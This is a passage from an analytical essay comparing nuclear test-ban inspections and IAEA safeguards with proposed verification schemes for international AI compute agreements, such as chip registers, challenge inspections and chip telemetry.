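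The limit on radiation measurements would be more useful to copy. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that monitoring needs "filterability", meaning that a monitor should be able to learn only whether the other side is complying, and the other side should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A radiation meter that shows only whether relevant radiation is present partly achieves this by simple physical means. The AI equivalent would be an instrument that reported whether a forbidden training run was under way and nothing about the model. Daley still considers it a conjecture that this could work against a determined state.

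### Practising for an inspection nobody can request

Under its founding resolution, the Preparatory Commission had to prepare for inspections "from the entry into force of the Treaty" by drafting a manual, training inspectors, and acquiring and testing equipment. The parties would still have to approve the manual and the equipment list at their first conference, and settle who may serve as an inspector. The secretariat has 60 days after entry into force to circulate a list of candidates, and each state then has 30 days to object to any of them. It could therefore take about three months to establish which inspectors could be sent to which states.

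Chalmers and Wingo report that the secretariat has run tabletop exercises, tested individual techniques in the field and held two large exercises that combined several techniques. When they wrote in May 2024, it had scheduled a third for 2025. Such exercises can show whether a team finds what it is looking for in a country that has agreed to help, but not whether 30 governments would vote to send a team or how a host with something to hide would use its right to restrict access.

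According to a US National Academy of Sciences study cited by Chalmers and Wingo, an inspection would very probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tons of TNT. To be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network, according to the same study, a state would have to keep its test below about 100 tons. Because the two figures are so close, inspections may be more useful for proving that a suspicious event was nuclear than for catching tests too small for the seismometers. That proof would still matter, because in most of North Korea's tests no station detected any radioactivity.

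### Who has to act before inspectors leave

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite voting rule. Under its Article IX, a challenge inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. If half the members of each treaty's council favoured an inspection and the other half abstained, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but the CTBT inspection would not.

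But somebody still has to request an inspection, and governments may not want to accuse a great power's ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an automatic trigger that would avoid this problem, because an anomaly in the computing data would lead to an inspection even if no government wanted to request one.

The problem is real, but automation would shift the political dispute to how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. A great power could press for a high threshold to protect a friendly state, and that state could also refuse to admit inspectors. The Uppsala proposal leaves both points open.

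An automatic trigger would also remove a useful filter. The International Data Centre's software already leaves about a dozen events a day that it cannot screen out, which is too many to inspect. Under the CTBT, governments would decide which of these events, if any, justified requesting an inspection. Requiring a government to make the request prevents some justified inspections but also a great many pointless ones.

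A monitoring agency could raise suspected violations itself without leaving the decision to software. In MIRI's earlier treaty draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Executive Council may take up a case at a state's request or because the agency's own analysts have found something. In Daley's example of an AI agreement, the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. A jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests access itself when the evidence points to a violation.

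| | Who starts the process | What has to happen next | If the council is evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT | A state | 30 of 51 members approve | No inspection |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state | Fewer than 31 of 41 members object | Inspection |
| MIRI's earlier draft | A state or the agency's analysts | 8 of 15 members approve | No inspection |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An anomaly in the data | No vote mentioned | Presumably an inspection |

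Of these, the rule in MIRI's earlier draft seems the most practical for AI. Governments don't have to accuse each other, and people still review the evidence before inspectors leave for the site.

### MIRI's challenge inspections

Scher and colleagues modelled MIRI's challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have the same purpose and also come at short notice. But the voting rule is closer to the CTBT's, since the Council has to approve an inspection, not just refrain from blocking it.

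The earlier draft requires a majority of the 15-member Council to approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so no single one of them could protect an ally from inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours after the agency calls an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people or vehicles that leave it. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, though a majority of the Council could change that limit.

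Under the later agreement, the Council decides by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. The CTBT appears to prevent such a veto by letting the requesting and suspected states join its own council's debate only "without voting". That rule could not work in a council of two, because no member would be left to vote.

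A challenge inspection between the two leading powers would in effect be voluntary, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the monitoring of declared sites. The clause would be much stronger against other members, because the two powers could send inspectors to any of their territories. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to locate existing AI chips, together with supply-chain records, power monitoring and whistleblowers.

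### Three inspections, seven or twenty

A limit of 20 inspections a year recalls a dispute from early 1963, when, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. More inspections would have settled more doubtful cases, but also given foreign inspectors more chances to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

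Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. MIRI's 20 is also a judgement, and the earlier draft describes many of its figures as best guesses. The CTBT has no annual quota and relies instead on the vote, the penalties for abuse and a rule that no state has to accept two inspections at once. If each inspection ran for the full 60 days, a country could receive about six a year.

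Some illustrative arithmetic shows how quickly an AI monitoring system could exceed either number. Suppose that it tests each of 1,000 sites once a day and that 0.1 per cent of the tests on innocent sites raise an alarm. The expected number of false alarms in a year is then

1,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 365

If a third of the sites were in one country, about 122 of those alarms would come from that country, six times MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year. If one more alarm came from a real violation and the agency chose 20 of the 123 at random, it would have about a one in six chance of choosing the real one. To keep that country's false alarms down to 20 a year, the test could give a false alarm only about once in 6,000 times, and checking those alarms would still use up every inspection.

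The agency could wait for a second alarm at the same site the next day. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce the total across all 1,000 sites from 365 a year to about one every three years. In practice, they would often not be independent. A company that processes a large batch of documents every night may set off the same alarm every night, and the repeated alarms will not show that the job is harmless.

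Asking the company to explain each alarm might be practical. At 365 alarms a year, the agency would send about one question a day. About two questions would be open at any time under the CTBT's 48-hour limit for a direct question, or about five under the five-day limit in MIRI's drafts. A small staff could handle that, whereas 365 inspections a year would need a far larger one. Most alarms would have to end with an explanation, such as a job record that matches the power readings, so that inspectors could concentrate on the few cases where the explanation was unconvincing.

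Clarification also helps when someone breaks a rule by accident. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a permitted nuclear experiment could briefly produce a forbidden explosion by mistake, and that other states may not treat this like a deliberate test. A developer could similarly misjudge the size of a training run and exceed a FLOP limit. MIRI's earlier draft requires a party that discovers such a run to report it and halt it. Asking the party privately gives it a chance to do so before a public dispute begins. Chalmers and Wingo conclude from cases under the chemical and biological weapons treaties that states find it easier to build confidence in private than to resolve a concern in public.

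Questioning an operator before inspecting it warns a cheater. The CTBT limits this problem by having preparations for the inspection proceed at the same time, and an AI agency could do the same. The agency could also require the operator to preserve its records and leave its chips in place as soon as it receives the question. An operator that had already broken the treaty might ignore this requirement, but missing records would be a reason to inspect.

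Combining an automatic trigger with an annual limit would create another weakness. A government could let its companies run harmless jobs that look like forbidden training, use up its 20 inspections by the spring and start the forbidden training in the summer. With human review, analysts could notice the pattern and save some inspections.

### What would be left to find

An underground nuclear explosion leaves evidence that the tester can't remove. The aftershocks eventually stop and some of the radioactive gases decay within weeks, so the CTBT's inspectors have to arrive quickly. But the cavity, the broken rock around it and much of the radioactive debris stay in the ground. Inspectors could still recover a sample by drilling at the end of an inspection that ran for the maximum of 130 days.

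A training run doesn't alter its site the way a nuclear explosion does. The chips look the same afterwards, and the operator can immediately go back to using them to answer customers' questions. The run leaves behind information, such as logs, saved copies of the model at various stages and the finished model. The operator can erase the logs and send the model elsewhere over a network, so searching vehicles at the gate would not prevent its removal. An inspector who arrived later could establish that the site was able to carry out the run, but a satellite image may already have suggested that.

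This gap would be smaller at declared sites if operators had to create evidence as they worked. In Daley's example, national law requires laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. Inspectors could then reconstruct what the chips had done. They would depend on a system installed before the violation, whereas inspectors at a nuclear test site need no such help from the tester.

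A secret site would have no such records, but inspectors might not need them. Both MIRI drafts ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared facility, whatever its owner does with it, so inspectors would only have to find and count the chips. That is much easier than proving that a training run took place, which makes challenge inspections more promising against hidden hardware than against hidden use of known hardware.

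Cluster size would also affect how easily chips could be removed before an inspection. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and nobody could remove them in 24 hours without attracting attention. But three such servers would exceed the limit, and someone could take them away in a van before anyone was watching the gate.

Testimony is another source of evidence that is hard to erase. MIRI's earlier draft requires states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to offer them and their families asylum. It also suggests that the agency interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics. A large secret project would need engineers, suppliers and electricians, any of whom might talk. But testimony may come months or years late, and the agency cannot count on receiving it.

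Even strong evidence may come too late to be of much use. A system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". After a nuclear test, the tester usually still has to turn the result into weapons it can deliver, whereas a trained model is already the finished product. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast challenge process and consequences agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market.

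The lower the compute limit, the faster the process must be. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. Inspectors on the CTBT's timetable would miss the whole run, and inspectors on MIRI's timetable would too if the Council took more than a few hours to vote. With 1,000 chips, the run would take 12 days, and inspectors on either timetable could arrive before it ended if the alarm came in the first day or two. At a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, even 32,000 H100s would need about a year, which would leave time for questions, a vote and an inspection during the run.

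## What AI proposals take from IAEA safeguards instead

Inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run may find little trace of it, so most AI proposals would put monitoring in place beforehand. They draw on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which track nuclear material, which is useful but dangerous, through lawful facilities.

IAEA safeguards start with a state declaring its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Each facility draws up an itemised list of the type, quantity, location and form of its material, and any changes since the last list, according to Krawec (2026) in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper from a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The agency compares these lists with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing.

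Between visits the agency relies on equipment. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. By Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count, inspectors carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. (Scher and colleagues count only some 700 facilities, which would make it about four.)

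Two legal texts matter most for the AI proposals. INFCIRC/153, the model for the IAEA's standard agreements with states, obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, lets inspectors look for nuclear material that a state has not declared. By June 2025, 144 states had agreed to such inspections.

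The table lists the closest AI counterparts in MIRI's agreement and in a 2025 proposal for a "compute pause button", which would stop training runs above a set size.

| Safeguards tool | Scher and colleagues | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
|---|---|---|
| State declarations | Register of chip clusters, updated every 90 days | Registry of chip production and sales |
| Accounting for material | Notice of transfers, certificates for destroyed chips | Ownership record for each chip |
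| Oversight of the supply chain | Monitoring of chip factories | Tracking of chipmaking tools and components |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements | Chips that report their own use |
| Routine inspections | Continuous on-site checks of chip use | Physical audits of data centres |
| Additional Protocol | Interviews with researchers | – |
| Confidentiality under INFCIRC/153 | Duty to protect commercial and state secrets | Chips that prove compliance without revealing the work |

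### MIRI's chip accounts

Both MIRI drafts treat AI chips much as the IAEA treats uranium. Each state registers every cluster above the 16-chip limit and describes how the chips are connected, which affects what they can train. It sends an updated register at least every 90 days, while the Additional Protocol requires formal reports once a year.

A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, even within its own borders. In the earlier draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the monitoring agency only has to have a chance to watch the move. In the later draft, the Coalition Technical Body must also approve it. A broken chip counts as a working one until the monitors certify that it has been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep using them.

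Monitoring of new chips begins in the factories that make the memory and processors, and continues through packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared cluster. The drafts normally let members sell each other chips but require a case-by-case assessment for sales of chipmaking machines, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory could supply a state with chips long after that state had left the agreement. The later draft would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

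For factory monitoring, Scher and colleagues cite both the IAEA and the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant for thirteen years and checked the trucks leaving it, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA adds experience with a long supply chain and with advising builders on how to make a plant easy to inspect.

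IAEA safeguards also offer a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories, which a treaty on chips would otherwise leave out even though they are the most important place to count chips.

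The drafts call for continuous on-site verification once the chips are running. Possible methods include resident inspectors, power and network measurements, and re-running some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. This is far more intensive than two to four visits a year. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would need 670 to 2,650 inspectors, though many of those sites may do no AI work. For comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors.

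Military and intelligence data centres could get lighter treatment, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. That would probably make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also make a military data centre the best place to cheat.

The confidentiality clause in Scher and colleagues' proposal closely follows INFCIRC/153. In one footnote on protecting secrets, they even write "the IAEA" where they must mean their own Coalition Technical Body. Unlike the IAEA, which keeps state declarations confidential, that body would have to give the United States and China everything it received.

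The main practice that AI proposals take from the Additional Protocol is interviewing people on site. American and Chinese officials would question researchers who used to work on restricted topics, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing a good share of them seems feasible. It is unclear whether researchers would speak freely in front of an official from their own government.

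### Customer checks and chips that count

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents four of its measures as mirroring the IAEA's system. Cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of anyone renting a large amount of computing power. An international body would track the tools and materials needed to make advanced chips. The chips would report their own use, and auditors would visit data centres.

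The customer checks come from banking, where the law requires banks to know who their customers are, and have little to do with the IAEA. The proposal's example of enforcement is the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024. The checks cover customers who rent chips but own none, whom a chip register misses.

Chip telemetry is the most ambitious of the four. In its strongest form, each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor. The processor would count the chip's operations and attach a receipt to each intermediate result. A verifier could then add up the receipts to learn the total FLOP used to produce a finished model, without seeing the model. The processor could also stop the chip at the limit, whereas an IAEA seal can only show that someone broke it.

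Such chips don't exist yet and, by the proposal's estimate, would take several years of research. A simpler version, in which a chip needs a new licence after a set number of operations, could be released as a software update within a year, but a well-resourced operator might get around it. A developer might also split one big run into many small ones, each under the cap.

### Which tools could work soon

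In her paper, Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools by how hard each would be to build for AI, who would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. She discusses three in detail, but takes no position on whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA.

She rates a database of public information highest. The IAEA's version searches news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media for chosen keywords twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day discarding irrelevant items and correcting labels. A version for AI governance could collect model releases, patents and shipping data on computing hardware, and independent researchers could start it without anyone's permission.

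Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States already send the IAEA extra trade data or report more often than they must, and AI companies could likewise publish more about misuse, outside audits and their use of computing. The hardware inventory, an itemised list of everything in a data centre, gets the lowest rating because it needs an authority that can compel companies to submit it.

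MIRI's drafts therefore depend most on the tool she considers least feasible. The two positions are compatible because her ratings concern how easily someone could introduce a tool under present conditions, while MIRI's drafts assume a treaty. But the parts of safeguards available without a treaty are the weaker ones, because a company decides what to report voluntarily and a public database contains only what somebody has published.

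Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because it compares three kinds of information: what states declare, what inspectors find, and what comes from elsewhere, such as public sources or other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state does not control. AI monitoring could copy this before it had any inspectors, for instance by checking a company's published figures against satellite images and chip sales.

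### The argument for following the chips

The proposals' argument for preferring safeguards to the test ban is reasonably clear, although it doesn't appear in quite this form in any of them. It has three premises: monitors can count AI chips, most AI computing is lawful, and nobody can tell lawful from forbidden computing without access to the site.

The first holds up well for chips already in the system. Uranium can be a powder, a gas or a solution, so inspectors have to measure it, with some error. Chips come in whole numbers and usually have serial numbers. The accounting takes one line:

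*missing* = *at the start* + *received* − *sent away* − *destroyed* − *found*

Suppose a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 400, sends away 200 and destroys 40 under supervision. It should have 10,160. If inspectors find 10,136, then 24 are missing. That is only three eight-chip servers, but if they held H100s and were in one undeclared building, they would exceed MIRI's 16-chip limit.

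Inspectors would probably miss the loss in a spot check. The register would list 1,270 servers, and they would have to check about 680 of them, chosen at random, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Seals help because nobody has to recount a rack whose seal is intact.

Chips outside the system are a much bigger problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that factories make millions of AI chips a year, that the chips are easy to carry, and that civilians use them everywhere. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three hours.

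Every proposal that limits only large training runs can offer companies a bargain like the one IAEA safeguards offer countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries may run reactors if they accept inspection, and companies could keep running existing models for their customers on the same condition. The test ban cannot offer this bargain because it allows no nuclear explosions that inspectors could supervise.

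This premise could weaken, however. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem to do much to advance superintelligence, but models have become much more capable since. If running a model also became dangerous, monitors would have to judge what it was doing for its users, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than spotting a training run.

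As for the third premise, a site that trains a model can have the same chips and the same kind of building as one that answers questions. A power meter might tell them apart, but it has to be installed on the site's own supply. Chips with secure reporting built in could eventually make physical access less important. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable government could not secretly defeat, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published.

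But access to the site is not enough either, and this is the most serious objection to the comparison with nuclear material. Inspectors can learn a good deal from the location and composition of fissile material. If plutonium is missing from a store, something is wrong, and a sample from an enrichment plant can show that the uranium is more enriched than the operator declared. A chip, however, can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, and it looks the same afterwards.

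I think the objection shows that accounting alone could not verify a limit on training, but accounting is still needed because inspectors must know where the chips are before they can check what the chips do. The IAEA's experience offers the least help with the hardest part of the job, which is checking how the chips are used.

### A forbidden run at a declared site

The operator of a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could say that all of them are used to answer customers' questions but secretly use 1,000 for a training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

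The register is accurate and every seal is intact. Satellite images show the same building as before. Test-ban inspectors might arrive in time, but only if something had already raised suspicion.

Cameras and seals could still help by keeping the wiring fixed. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than using it to answer questions does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. This looks less secure than it did, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, according to work cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

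Re-running the operator's work is more promising. Monitors could pick a chip and a minute at random, ask the operator what the chip was doing, and repeat the calculation on a machine they trust. Each check would have a one in ten chance of landing on the secret run. The chance of missing it every time would fall to about 1 per cent (0.9⁴⁴) after 44 checks, which is fewer than four a day over 12 days.

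The operator could cheat by handing over a harmless calculation that the chip never ran, so the checks need a record made while the chip is running, by equipment the operator can't alter. Monitors would also have to handle customers' data and the company's software, so the confidentiality rules would matter from the start.

The test-ban regime offers little in this case. Its clarification rules could resolve an odd result quickly, and member states could share some of the readings. Almost everything else has to come from a system to which the operator has already granted access, such as IAEA safeguards.

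### A data centre nobody declared

Suppose a government keeps 1,000 H100s in a building it never declared. The chips would need the same 12 days, but no inspector visits the building, it has no seals to check, and the register doesn't list it.

Accounting can detect missing chips only if they were once recorded. If a thousand chips left a monitored factory and never reached a declared site, the records would show an obvious gap. Someone has to search for chips that were smuggled or bought before the agreement, because their absence would not show up in the records.

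Scher and colleagues rate how useful each search method is for finding clusters of different sizes. They consider satellites and power monitoring very useful to international monitors for clusters down to 10,000 H100s. At 1,000, satellites are only somewhat useful and power monitoring no longer counts as useful. Sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers remain very useful down to 16. These ratings are judgements, not test results. Their rating of mandatory reporting as very useful at every size is hard to accept, because a government with a secret data centre is unlikely to report it.

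Their timetable would also leave many small clusters unmonitored when the agreement's 120-day deadline passed. Under the appendix on finding chips, monitors would be expected to cover clusters above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to cover the rest.

The IAEA mostly visits declared sites, so it has also needed information from others to find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from member states helped it with Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence prompted its demand for a special inspection in North Korea.

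The test ban offers more than IAEA safeguards for dealing with undeclared sites, because its monitoring does not depend on what a state has declared and its inspectors could go anywhere on a member's territory if the Executive Council agreed. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also reaches beyond declared material, but MIRI's drafts use challenge inspections for undeclared AI sites instead. Monitors need both detection and access for these sites, because a satellite can pick out a suspicious building but can't show whether it contains AI chips, and inspectors can't use a right of entry unless they know where to go.

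| Tool | Forbidden run at a declared site | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and accounting (IAEA) | Shows nothing wrong | Shows a gap if the chips were once registered |
| Seals and cameras (IAEA) | Reveal rewiring or removal | No use |
| Continuous checks of chip use (beyond normal IAEA practice) | The main defence | No use |
| Interviews and wider access (Additional Protocol) | Staff may reveal the run | May lead inspectors to the site or let them in |
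| Wide-area detection (test ban) | Little use | Can find large sites, but small ones need other sources |
| Inspection beyond declared sites (test ban) | May come too late | Can confirm that the chips are there |

### Whether the IAEA should do the job itself

Because AI monitoring proposals borrow so much from the IAEA, the agency itself might seem the natural choice to run the monitoring. It has inspectors, equipment, a working arrangement with Taiwan and long experience of protecting industrial secrets, with criminal penalties for staff who leak them. An AI treaty that used the IAEA would also not need to build a new organisation in 120 days.

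Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want a purpose-built inspectorate, reject the idea in half a sentence without arguing the point directly. Their reasons may be the three problems they see in comparing AI with arms control (dual use, pay and speed).

AI's dual-use nature is, if anything, a reason to borrow from the IAEA, because the agency has always dealt with material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

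Pay is a better reason to create a new body. It could set its own salaries, while the IAEA would have to explain to its nuclear inspectors why their new colleagues earned so much more. A new body could also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An organisation that does nothing else may also find it easier to keep revising the inspection rules.

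They do not mention a further reason, which is that the IAEA's full safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Brazil, while the nuclear powers accept inspections of civilian sites only voluntarily. An AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, and the IAEA has never had the authority over them that verifying it would require.

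None of the other proposals gives the task to the IAEA either. MIRI's drafts, Belfield's plan and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* all call for new bodies, even where they copy the agency's methods. On balance, a new body seems the right choice, mainly because of pay and the position of the nuclear powers. The IAEA could still train the first inspectors and share its designs for seals and cameras, which would save a new body some time, and MIRI's deadlines are tight.
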